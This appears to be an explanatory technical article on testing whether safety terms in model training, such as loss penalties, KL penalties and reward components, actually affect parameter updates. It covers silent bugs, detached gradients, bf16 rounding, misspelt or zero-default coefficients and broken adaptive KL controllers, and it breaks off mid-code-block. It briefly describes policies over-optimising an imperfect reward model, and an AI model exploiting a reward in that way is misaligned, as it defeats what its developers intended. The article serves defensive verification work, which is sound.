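# Testing Safety-Relevant Training Terms for Silent Failure in Machine Learning Code

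## How a training objective is built and why its bugs can be silent

A safety term is any part of a machine learning model's training that developers include to make the model safer. It can be a penalty on unwanted behaviour, a component of the reward, a dataset, or a rule that keeps some information out of the reward. Each of these is code or data inside a large program, and it can stop working while the rest of the program keeps running. In such a silent failure, the run finishes without an error message, the usual charts look normal, and the developers don't realise that the model never received the intended safety training. Ordinary software testing has methods for finding silent failures, but they need some adapting because nobody knows in advance what a correctly trained model looks like.

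### Loss, gradient and optimiser step

A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means changing the parameters until the formula gives useful outputs. To guide these changes, developers use a loss, which is a single number computed on a batch of examples. The loss is lower when the outputs are better. A language model's loss, for example, is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

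The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. An optimiser is the piece of software that uses these slopes to change the parameters. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of each slope:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

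A large model has billions of parameters, so software has to compute the slopes, using a method called automatic differentiation. PyTorch is one of the main training libraries, and its official tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), explains the method with the formula $Q = 3a^3 - b^2$. While the program computes $Q$, the library records every operation in a graph that links the result back to $a$ and $b$. To get the gradient, it then works backwards through the graph from $Q$, applying the chain rule at each operation. The slope is $9a^2$ for $a$ and $-2b$ for $b$. The library stores each slope with the number it belongs to, where the optimiser reads it, and builds a new graph for the next step.

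A quantity can pass a gradient to the parameters only if the computation graph contains a path between them. Programmers often leave such paths out on purpose. The PyTorch tutorial takes a pretrained image classifier, freezes everything except a new last layer, and still passes all the parameters to the optimiser. Only the last layer changes, and no error appears. Programmers can also cut a computed value out of the graph, which is called detaching it. The program still calculates the value and can plot it, but the value doesn't change any parameters.

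### A penalty in the loss

The plainest way to add a safety term is to add a number to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the model does its job. The penalty $R$ grows as the model does more of what the developers want to discourage. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss. Gradients add, so the gradient of the whole objective is $\nabla L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \nabla R$, and every update is a compromise between the two terms.

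A toy model with one parameter can show what a fault does. Its task loss is $L_{\text{task}} = (\theta - 3)^2$, its penalty is $R = \theta^2$, and the penalty's weight is $\lambda = 1$. Training starts at $\theta = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.1, where the total loss is 4 + 1 = 5. The task slope is −4 and the penalty slope is +2, for a total of −2, so the first step moves $\theta$ to 1.2. After many steps, $\theta$ settles at 1.5, where the two slopes cancel.

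If $R$ is detached, the program still prints a loss of 5 on the first step, but the only slope left is −4, so $\theta$ moves to 1.4. It ends up at 3, where the task loss is 0 and the penalty is 9, compared with 2.25 for each in the correct run. A developer can see $R$ climb by plotting it, but the run will look better than the correct one if they plot only the task loss.

### Policy, reward and the KL penalty

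For much of what developers want from a language model, such as a helpful tone or a program that works, there is no single right text to compare with word by word. They use reinforcement learning instead. The model in training is the policy: given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software samples a completion from them. Either a second network trained on human preferences, the reward model, or a program that checks the answer then gives the completion a score, the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes the core of the update as

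$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the text $a$ after the prompt $s$. The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the sampled text more likely. $\Psi$ is a number for how good the text was: if it is positive the text becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less. The reward therefore enters only as a weight. No slope runs back through the reward model or the checking program.

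A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that trains against it for long enough can reach text that scores well and is bad. Lambert gives repeated text, switches of language and readable mathematics with badly wrong answers as examples. The usual remedy is to compare the policy with a reference model, most often a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and to charge a price for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

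$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a completion and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over completions that the policy produces. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it becomes large when the policy often produces text that the reference model almost never produces. A completion that is a hundred times more likely under the policy than under the reference contributes about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). Training maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the divergence.

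The objective has an exact best solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\propto$ means that the right-hand side must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward text. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to whichever text scores highest, however unlikely it is under the reference model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the aim in practice is to move the policy enough to improve behaviour without optimising the reward outside the region where it is reliable. If the reference model has already had safety training, the penalty also helps to preserve the effects of that training.

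Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a common range for $\beta$ in *Lecture 4* of the course that goes with the book. According to *Lecture 10* of the same course, early work on language models used a controller that adjusted $\beta$ during the run to hold the divergence near a target. One current open codebase fixes $\beta$ at 0.05. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models switch off the KL penalty entirely, so a $\beta$ of zero is a fault only if someone intended a different value.

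The KL penalty can go in the reward or in the loss. In PPO, a long-established reinforcement learning algorithm, the code usually subtracts $\beta$ times the KL value from the reward before computing the weight $\Psi$. In GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores several completions of one prompt against each other, the code computes the weight from the rewards alone and adds the KL penalty to the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) describes the KL value in the reward as a detached coefficient, whereas in the loss the gradient has to flow through it. Detaching the KL value is therefore correct in the first arrangement but stops the penalty from affecting training in the second, so a reviewer who sees a detached value needs to know where the code uses it to tell whether it is a bug. The formula that estimates the divergence from samples can also be wrong.

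### Crashes, silent bugs and the oracle problem

Most programmers learn about their mistakes from crashes, which print an error and usually point to a line. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish these bugs from silent ones, which raise no error but give wrong outputs, wrong gradients or poor performance. Their tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, and about three quarters of them had been there for more than three years despite the library's very large number of users.

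Silent bugs are also common. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that checks language model training before long runs. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. The paper also cites an earlier study of 1,000 fixed bugs in deep learning frameworks, 24.3% of which gave incorrect results without a crash. That percentage probably understates how common silent bugs are, since a bug has to be noticed before it can be fixed. Both counts cover training software in general, so they don't give a rate for safety terms.

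Developers mostly watch the loss curve, which is weak evidence that the training code is correct. A falling curve shows that the model is fitting the text it receives, as Wen and colleagues point out, but not that it is the right text or that each step updates the parameters correctly. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) plotted a correct run against one with a known bug, which selected the wrong word representations when the model was split across several processors. The two loss curves took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to differ by 3%. A developer with only the buggy curve could not have measured that difference.

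The standard tools of software testing have the same difficulty. A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the answer the programmer expects. An assertion is a condition that the program checks as it runs, signalling an error if the condition is false. Both depend on somebody knowing what the right behaviour is. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the term test oracle for a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. They say crashes have an implicit oracle, because a crash is a fault in almost any program. The oracle problem is that somebody has to supply an oracle for everything else.

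They consider the problem worst for programs written to find an answer nobody has yet. Programs that train models are of this kind, since developers who already had the correct parameters would have no reason to train. Two correct runs can also end with different parameters, because training involves random sampling and rounding. One way around the problem is to compare the program with a second implementation of the same computation, as Jiang and colleagues do when they check a distributed version against a simple single-processor one. But a penalty that a team wrote for one project may well have no second implementation.

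Training code can be tested with partial oracles even though it lacks a full one. Nobody can state what the final parameters should be, but whoever wrote a penalty can state a good deal about a single step, for example that the penalty must be above zero on an input that plainly breaks the rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that silent bugs in general need custom oracles like this, because what counts as correct depends on what each function is for. Whoever added the term therefore has to supply the oracle, since a general-purpose tool has no information about which numbers were meant to make the model safer.

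### Why task metrics hide a missing penalty

Everything so far applies to training code of any kind. Safety terms have a further problem, which follows from the shape of the objective. Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters that minimise $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$, with $\lambda$ above zero, and let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that minimise $L_{\text{task}}$ alone, which is what training aims at when the penalty has dropped out. By definition nothing has a lower task loss than $\theta_0$, so

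$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0) \le L_{\text{task}}(\theta_1)$$

And because $\theta_1$ is the best choice for the full objective, whatever it gives up in task loss it must win back in penalty:

$$\lambda \left[ R(\theta_0) - R(\theta_1) \right] \ge L_{\text{task}}(\theta_1) - L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0) \ge 0$$

Deleting the penalty from the objective therefore cannot raise the task loss or lower the penalty's value. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, the highest achievable average reward is at least as high without the KL penalty as with it. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) describes how, in practice, too strong a penalty limits learning and too weak a penalty lets the policy drift.

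A bug that damages the task part of the objective lowers accuracy, and somebody looks for the cause. If a bug removes the penalty instead, accuracy holds steady or rises a little, and the team is likely to credit any improvement to whatever they last changed on purpose. Even a team that investigates every drop in its main metric would have no reason to look for this bug.

The inequality applies only to exact minima, which real runs do not reach, and only to loss on the training data. Many penalties exist to improve results on new data, so losing one can hurt the metric that developers care about. Some penalties also keep the optimisation stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL term from a GRPO baseline made training collapse on tasks where reward was rare and came only at the end, with the error growing as the run went on. That term was meant to stabilise training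 by tying the policy to the recent version of itself that had produced the training samples, rather than to a separate reference model. A bug that dropped it would have been obvious during the run. The terms most likely to be lost silently are those that only reduce task performance, such as a penalty on behaviour that happens to earn reward.

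## What it means for a safety term to be active

A safety term is active if the parameter update with the term differs from the update without it, in the intended direction, on the inputs where the term should apply. Task metrics are not enough to check this, because they can look fine without the penalty. A chart of the penalty's value is not enough either. In the one-parameter model, the detached penalty produced values as high as 9 without affecting training.

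### Comparing two updates

To apply the definition to a penalty, a developer takes one small step with the penalty and one without it, starting both from the same parameters $\theta$, batch, random seed and optimiser state. If $\Delta_{\text{on}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ are the resulting changes to the parameters, the penalty is active on that batch when

$$R(\theta + \Delta_{\text{on}}) < R(\theta + \Delta_{\text{off}})$$

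Here $R$ is the penalty the developers intended, recalculated on the same batch after each step. Identical updates would make the two sides equal, so the strict inequality tests both whether the updates differ and in which direction.

In the one-parameter model, for example, with the parameter now written $w$, the task loss is $(w-3)^2$, the penalty is $w^2$ and $\lambda$ is 1. At $w = 2$, the task slope is −2 and the penalty slope is +4. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step with the penalty moves $w$ to 1.8. Detaching the penalty leaves only the task slope, so the step moves $w$ to 2.2. The intended penalty is 3.24 at $w = 1.8$ and 4.84 at $w = 2.2$. The correct program passes because its step gives a lower penalty than a step without the penalty term. The detached program fails because its step is the same as a step without the term.

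Before the step, both programs print a penalty of 4 and a total loss of 5. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.Tensor.detach*, the detached copy shares its stored numbers with the original and never requires a gradient, so printing the value cannot reveal the fault. Comparing the programs after one step distinguishes them, even if nobody knows where either run would end.

Other kinds of safety term need a different quantity in place of $R$. For a reward component, the developer can measure the probability of an unwanted completion, which should be lower after the step with the component than after the step without it. For a safety dataset, the developer measures the loss on the answers that the safety examples teach, and removes those examples from the batch for the step without the term.

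A rule that keeps information out of the reward should instead leave the reward unchanged when that information changes. For example, a rule might require the reward to ignore the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. If the rule is active, rewriting the chain of thought without changing the answer will not change the reward. This test is informative only if the grader would have scored the two versions differently without the rule.

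### Five levels between a setting and a safer model

Between writing down a coefficient and getting a safer model, a term has to get through five levels:

1. Configured: the settings of the run include the term, with a coefficient above zero.
2. Computed: the program calculates the term's value from the current model and data.
3. Connected to the parameters: the value contributes to the gradient, or to the reward that weights the gradient.
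4. Large enough to matter: the contribution changes the stored parameters by more than a negligible amount.
5. Effective on behaviour: the trained model does less of what the developers wanted to discourage.

Each can hold while the next fails. For example, a program can accept a setting and never use it. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) found a case in SmolVLA, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Its code accepts an option to store the weights in 32-bit precision but ignores it. Singh first read the code and judged the default safe, then built the real training setup and found 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights in a 16-bit format. This setting controls a number format, but a program can ignore a coefficient in the same way.

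The detached penalty is computed but not connected. The code faults that cause this are varied enough to need separate treatment. A connected term can also change nothing because of rounding. The 16-bit format in Singh's study, bf16, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers near a weight $w$ are between $|w|/256$ and $|w|/128$ apart. Adding an update smaller than $|w|/512$ to a bf16 weight therefore gives a sum that rounds back to the old value.

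The one-parameter model does this at a learning rate of 0.001. Starting from $w = 2$, one update should move $w$ to 1.998 with the penalty and to 2.002 without it. The bf16 numbers nearest to 2 are about 1.992 and 2.016, so both results round to 2. The penalty has a correct value and a correct gradient of 4, but the stored parameter is the same with or without it.

Here rounding removes the task update too, but in other cases it can remove a regulariser and leave part of the task training in place. Many optimisers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step by multiplying it by $1 - \eta\lambda$. In two of the codebases Singh examined, that factor changes a weight by less than $|w|/512$, so rounding cancels the decay at every step while the larger task updates still take effect. The usual remedy is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights and add the updates to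 that. In the runs without a master copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every check.

The damage was barely visible in the training loss. At a tenth of the default learning rate, a larger robot model completed 5.1% of its test tasks without the 32-bit copy and 80.9% with it, although the loss fell to 0.25 without the copy and 0.19 with it. Even the runs with the copy were undertrained at that rate. The gap was smaller at the default rate, where the model completed 89.0% of the tasks without the copy and 97.7% with it.

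In reinforcement learning, the program that samples text often uses a bf16 copy of the 32-bit weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) tested a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and found that only 0.4 to 0.5% of the weights in the sampling copy changed at each step. A weight that drifts steadily needs roughly 50 to 200 steps to reach the next bf16 value. A safety term can therefore be active in the 32-bit weights while the sampling copy hardly changes. Anyone applying the definition has to say which set of weights they are comparing, and a difference that is missing from the sampling copy after one step may still appear after more steps.

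A term's coefficient is a poor guide to whether its update is large enough to change behaviour. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to conduct therapy conversations with simulated patients. A second model rated nine therapy skills from 0 to 1, and the reward was the sum of these ratings minus 0.1 for each of four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as recommending specific drugs or failing to address a crisis. Although each penalty was small relative to the maximum skill score of 9, human raters found safety violations at a rate of 0.20 after training, down from 0.38. The drop may not be due to the penalties alone, because the same reward also trained the therapy skills. A developer would have to repeat the run with the penalty set to zero to separate the two effects.

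In their setup, a correct penalty can also fail to affect the update when there is a violation. They used GRPO, and each group of conversations had the same simulated patient. If every conversation in the group contains the same single violation, each reward and the group average drop by 0.1, so the differences between them, which drive the update, don't change. The penalty changes the update only when some conversations in the group break the rule more than others. For an algorithm like this, the "input" in the definition has to be a whole group, and a fair test needs a group with both safe and unsafe conversations.

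### Weak, reversed, misdirected and badly specified terms

When a model misbehaves, developers may say that the safety term "isn't working", which can mean several different faults. The table uses the one-parameter model to compare four of them with the correct program, with a learning rate of 0.1 in every run.

| Version of the penalty | $w$ after one step from 2 | Final $w$ | Final task loss | Final logged penalty |
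|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Inactive (detached) | 2.2 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Weak, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 2.196 | 2.97 | 0.0009 | 8.82 |
| Wrong sign, $\lambda = -0.1$ | 2.24 | 3.33 | 0.11 | 11.1 |
| Wrong target ($v^2$ instead of $w^2$) | 2.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The weak penalty satisfies the definition, since 2.196 is slightly closer to zero than 2.2. Its final numbers are almost the same as those of the detached penalty, so a team cannot tell from them which fault it has. A larger coefficient fixes a weak penalty but has no effect on a detached one, which would still leave $w$ at 3 with $\lambda = 100$.

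A coefficient that is adequate for a small model can also be too weak for a larger one. *GQA-μP* (2026) analyses how weight decay should change with a network's width (the number of units in each layer). If developers scale it wrongly, the decay either overwhelms the learning or is so small relative to the other updates that it has almost no effect. Copying a setting from a small trial run to a large one therefore doesn't guarantee that a term keeps the same strength.

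A penalty with the wrong sign changes the update in the wrong direction, which is why the definition requires more than a difference from the unpenalised update. The mistake is easy to miss in the table because the coefficient is small. At $\lambda = -1$, the two squares cancel and leave a total loss of $9 - 6w$, which decreases without bound as $w$ grows, so the run would diverge.

In the last row, the program has a second parameter, $v$, that the task doesn't use, and the penalty acts on $v$ by mistake. The optimiser drives $v$ to zero, so the logged penalty falls to 0, which looks better than the correct run's 2.25. A test that only checked whether the penalty changes some parameter would pass. The definition catches the fault because $R$ is the intended penalty, $w^2$, which is 4.84 after either step.

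A badly specified term has correct code, but its formula penalises the wrong thing. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earlier method that penalises a language model using a cost model, a network that scores how harmful an answer is. A novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the reply was that it can't be done without a lockpick and the character should call a locksmith or wait. The earlier cost model gave this harmless reply a score of 0.80, which counted as unsafe, while the paper's own model gave it 0.05. A penalty built on the earlier score could be active and still train the model away from harmless answers. Checks on the training code can't find this kind of mistake, so people have to compare the scores with their own judgement.

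### Terms that are zero for good reasons

The definition applies only to inputs where the term should have an effect, because many correct terms are zero much of the time. A hinge penalty charges nothing until a quantity crosses a limit. Pandit and colleagues use one of the form

$$\lambda \max(0,\; C - d)$$

where $C$ is the average harmfulness of the model's answers according to the cost model and $d$ is the highest average they allow. While $C$ is below $d$, both the penalty and its gradient are exactly zero. The limit applies to the average, so even a batch with one harmful answer may produce no penalty.

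Suppose the one-parameter model has the hinge penalty $\max(0, w^2 - 4)$ instead of $w^2$. At $w = 1.5$, the penalty and its slope are both zero, so the next step moves $w$ to 1.8 whether the penalty works, is detached or is missing from the program. At $w = 2.5$, the penalty is 2.25 with a slope of 5, and the task slope is −1. The next step moves $w$ to 2.1 if the penalty works and to 2.6 if it is detached. A zero penalty on ordinary data therefore doesn't show whether the term works, and a developer has to test it with an input that breaks the limit.

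PyTorch can record a missing connection differently from a slope of zero. According to the documentation for its *Adam* optimiser, if gradients are cleared before a backward pass, a parameter that receives no gradient has the entry None afterwards. A connected parameter with a slope of zero can hold the number 0. In a normal run, the task loss reaches the same parameters and hides the difference, so the developer can see it only by computing the penalty's gradient separately.

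A penalty on distance from a starting point is zero at the start. When the reference model is a copy of the policy, the KL penalty is zero at the first step, and so is its exact gradient, because a KL divergence cannot be lower than zero. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty on changes in how strongly each training example expresses a pattern in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusing harmful requests. The changes are measured from before training, so this penalty is also zero at the first step. Most of the drift comes early, so the paper's improved method applies a strong penalty at first and then switches to ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty. A check at the first step or near the end of training would therefore find no effect from the penalty, even if the code were correct.

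Many schedules instead raise a coefficient from zero, which is known as a warm-up. An early case is *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), which trained a network to compress sentences into short lists of numbers and reconstruct them. Its loss includes a KL divergence between the compressed form and a fixed distribution. The weight on that divergence rises from zero to 1, and the paper plots the unweighted value alongside the weight. Someone who saw only the unweighted value would not know that the term had no influence on the first updates. Without the warm-up, the divergence fell to zero in most runs, and the network stopped using the compressed form. In that model, a divergence of zero meant the term had overpowered the rest of the objective, but the chart would look the same if the term were trivially satisfied.

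A loss term can have a non-zero value and no gradient by design. *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017) replaces its KL term with $\max(L_{\text{KL}}, \text{KL}_{\min})$, where the floor is typically between 0.10 and 0.50. Once the divergence is below the floor, the term is a positive constant with zero gradient. A penalty detached by mistake also has a positive value and no gradient, so a tester has to know the intended design to tell the two apart.

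Some methods adjust the coefficient based on the model's behavior. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the coefficient rose while the model's harmfulness exceeded the limit and fell once the model was within it. A shrinking coefficient can therefore mean that training is succeeding.

To distinguish a legitimate zero from a dead term in these cases, a developer must be able to state before the run where the term should apply. For a hinge, this is a condition on the outputs. For a schedule, it is the expected coefficient at each step, and for an adaptive coefficient, it is the rule for changing the coefficient.

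### L2 regularisation before batch normalisation

L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squares of a network's weights, which for a single weight is $w^2$. Developers usually add it to stop the network from fitting its training data with an overly complicated function. But van Laarhoven (2017) showed in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that it cannot do this directly when a normalisation step follows the weights.

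L2 regularisation can shrink a unit's weights without changing the function the network computes, if the network uses normalisation. Batch normalisation takes a unit's outputs across the batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If all the unit's weights double, its raw outputs double, as do their average and standard deviation, so the division cancels the change. Weight normalisation, a related method, divides the weights by the length of the weight vector instead. For a unit with weights 3 and 4, the length is 5, so the network uses 0.6 and 0.8. If L2 regularisation shrinks both weights by 10%, to 2.7 and 3.6, the penalty falls from 25 to 20.25 and the length falls to 4.5, but the network still uses 0.6 and 0.8.

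The regulariser does influence later training. With plain gradient descent, a step with the penalty gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta \nabla L_{\text{task}}(w)$$

Rescaling all the weights doesn't change the function, so we can divide the right-hand side by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ if that is positive. The result is an unpenalised step with a learning rate of $\eta / (1 - 2\eta\lambda)$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalised step produces the same function as an unpenalised one with a learning rate of about 0.11. The effect builds up over many steps because the same update changes the direction of smaller weights more. Van Laarhoven finds that the effective learning rate is $\eta / \|w\|^2$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weights, so halving the length quadruples the rate.

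Experiments on a small image classifier agreed with this. The test error stayed roughly constant when the learning rate and the penalty's coefficient changed together so that the effective learning rate stayed fixed. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the coefficient had almost no effect, except at large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) later found that, in networks with batch normalisation, the effective learning rate explains nearly all of the regulariser's benefit on new data. The argument applies less exactly to large language models. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that rescaling has some effect on practical versions of the transformer, the design behind these models. Stronger weight decay still led to more sudden jumps in the loss in each of the five normalisation arrangements it tested.

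This case is a problem for the definition. If $R$ is the sum of squared weights, the regulariser counts as active because it has a gradient, changes the weights and lowers $R$. But if the developers wanted a simpler function, the regulariser does not directly serve that purpose. So $R$ should measure what the developers care about in the model's outputs wherever they can write that down. A penalty on the parameters themselves needs a separate argument that it affects the outputs in the intended way.

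Comparing finished models would not establish what a term does either. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that conventional language models did much worse without weight decay when trained on the same billion words and word fragments 96 times. A team that saw this difference could correctly conclude that weight decay matters but still be wrong about what it does.

### L2 regularisation inside Adam

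The optimiser can also change what a penalty does. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with large and small gradients take steps of similar size. On the first step, both averages contain a single gradient, and after Adam corrects for the short history, the division leaves only that gradient's sign. Every parameter with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly the learning rate.

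As a result, a penalty can have no visible effect in a one-step comparison. In the one-parameter model at $w = 1$, the task slope is −4 and the penalty slope is +2, so the total slope is −2 with the penalty and −4 without it. Because both are negative, Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to 1.1 in either case. With Adam's default settings, the second step gives about 1.1988 with the penalty and 1.1998 without it. After two steps, a correctly connected penalty with a coefficient of 1 has changed $w$ by only about 0.001. Comparing the gradients reveals the penalty before any step is taken, because −2 and −4 are clearly different.

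The division also weakens the penalty for parameters that typically have larger gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that L2 regularisation and weight decay are equivalent in plain gradient descent, after adjusting for the learning rate, but differ in Adam. Suppose two weights have the same value and L2 regularisation adds 0.1 to the gradient of each. If the first weight's gradients are typically around 10 and the second's around 1, Adam scales the added term to about 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

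Their alternative, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of the gradient and separately shrinks every weight by the same proportion. They proved that in general no L2 coefficient reproduces this in an optimiser that scales each parameter's gradient differently. On image classification, AdamW reduced test error by 15% relative to Adam with L2 regularisation. In the one-parameter model at $w = 1$, decoupled decay of strength 2 subtracts 0.2 while the task step adds 0.1, so the first step moves $w$ to 0.9 instead of 1.1, and the decay's effect is visible in the one-step comparison.

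L2 regularisation and decoupled weight decay are easy to confuse because of their names. In PyTorch, Adam's `weight_decay` option adds an L2 term to the gradient, and its default is 0. Developers get the decoupled version only if they also turn on a second option, which is off by default. A team could read "weight decay" in a paper, set the option with that name, and train with a different regulariser from the paper's without seeing an error.

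L2 regularisation in Adam is still active under the definition, although its strength depends on the task gradients as well as on $\lambda$. The same is true of any safety penalty that developers add to a loss and train with Adam, because Adam rescales the combined gradient. A comparison of updates therefore has to use the same optimiser as the real run, preferably with running averages from partway through a run. A developer who has only a fresh optimiser should also compare the gradients, or run several steps before deciding that the penalty is missing.

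## How a safety term drops out of the code

A penalty's effect on the stored weights depends on the code that reads its coefficient from the settings file, the data it scores, the computation graph, an average over the batch and the optimiser. The penalty can drop out at any of these stages without an error message. The sketches below are in Python, where text after a # is a comment.

### Misspelt settings and defaults of zero

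A training program usually reads its settings from a table of names and values. Programmers often add a fallback value in case a name is missing:

```python
settings = {"kl_coeff": 0.05}          # the user's spelling
beta = settings.get("kl_coef", 0.0)    # the program's spelling
loss = task_loss + beta * kl
```

The user typed the setting's name with two f's, but the program reads a name with one, so `beta` is 0.0. The saved settings still list 0.05, and anyone who checks them will conclude that the penalty was on. The log shows a normal task loss. If the program also plots the unweighted KL divergence, the curve climbs further than it should, but only someone with a correct run for comparison would notice. A program that rejects unknown names would have stopped at the start.

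A coefficient can also be zero when the user has spelt everything correctly. TRL is Hugging Face's widely used library for training language models after their initial pretraining. Some of the models it trains divide their work among sub-networks called experts, and an auxiliary loss discourages them from sending most of the text to a few experts. Users switch this loss on in the model's settings, where its coefficient defaults to 0.001. Safety's *Trl*, a copy of the library's release notes on the site of a company that scans Python packages, lists a fix in version 0.12.0 for a bug that kept the coefficient at 0 throughout training in one of TRL's programs. The same release fixed a zero coefficient in four others. The auxiliary loss has nothing to do with safety, but a safety penalty could fail in the same way.

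Sometimes the zero is deliberate. In version 0.22.1, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's implementation of GRPO, gives β a default of 0.0, and with that value the program does not load the reference model. The default was 0.04 in the version 0.14.0 page and in an edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from around version 0.16.1, so it changed between roughly 0.16.1 and 0.22.1. The *TRL documentation* from around version 1.6 still gives 0.0.

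A script that never set β lost its KL penalty with that upgrade. TRL logs the KL divergence only when β is not zero, so the KL chart also disappears from the dashboard, and a missing chart is easier to overlook than one with a strange shape.

To justify the change, the maintainers cite several studies, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which found that GRPO does not need the KL term. They add that leaving it out has become common practice. Training without a reference model also takes less memory and runs faster. The later edition drops the earlier one's warning that a β of zero might be numerically unstable in long runs.

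Lambert's *Lecture 10* largely supports the maintainers for tasks where a program checks the answers, because rewards from such checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than those from a reward model. When Lambert and colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and their final recipe set β to zero. All of this concerns task performance and stability, but a team that wants the penalty to preserve earlier safety training has to set β itself.

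Libraries built on TRL can pass on its default. Unsloth, for example, has the same default of 0.0, according to its *Advanced RL Documentation*. In Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, the maintainers acknowledge that a renamed argument or a changed default in their library could cause an incident in somebody else's project. Setting β explicitly protects a script from changes to the default. A recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for reproducing part of DeepSeek-R1's training does this, setting β to 0.001.

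A KL chart is weak evidence that the KL penalty is active, either. *Lecture 10* shows the log of a public GRPO run made with different software, in which the divergence rises and then wanders while the reward climbs. That run had a β of zero, so the divergence was measured but not penalized.

### An adaptive coefficient with a broken meter

The controller that held the KL divergence near a target in early work on language models, from 2019, adjusted β after each update. *Lecture 10* gives the rule:

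$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t)$$

The error $e_t$ is the divergence's relative distance from the target, clipped to at most 0.2 in either direction, and $K$ is 0.1. β grows when the divergence is above the target, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and shrinks when the divergence is below it. Runs with different random seeds then end up at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

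The rule depends entirely on a correct measurement:

```python
kl = 0.0                                        # the reading is stuck
error = clip(kl / kl_target - 1, -0.2, 0.2)     # always -0.2
beta = beta * (1 + 0.1 * error)                 # shrinks by 2%
```

If the KL reading is stuck at zero, the relative error is −1, the clip function raises it to −0.2, and every update multiplies β by 0.98. β halves about every 34 updates, and after 200 it is at 1.8% of its starting value, so a β of 0.05 has fallen below 0.001. Meanwhile, the real divergence can grow without limit. The log contains a flat KL line, a smoothly falling β and probably a rising reward. The falling β is misleading because it normally means that the policy is well within its limit.

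Repairing the measurement doesn't restore the penalty at once. If the team resumes from a checkpoint with the shrunken β, the coefficient can grow by at most 2% per update and needs another 204 updates to return to its starting value. If the reading is instead stuck far above the target, β grows until the policy barely moves, and somebody investigates because the reward has stopped improving.

TRL has since deleted its version of this controller, but the same fault can occur in any method that adjusts a coefficient from a measured violation rate.

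### Inputs that leave nothing to penalise

One way to get a KL reading stuck at zero is to compare the policy with itself:

```python
reference = policy                   # a second name for the same model
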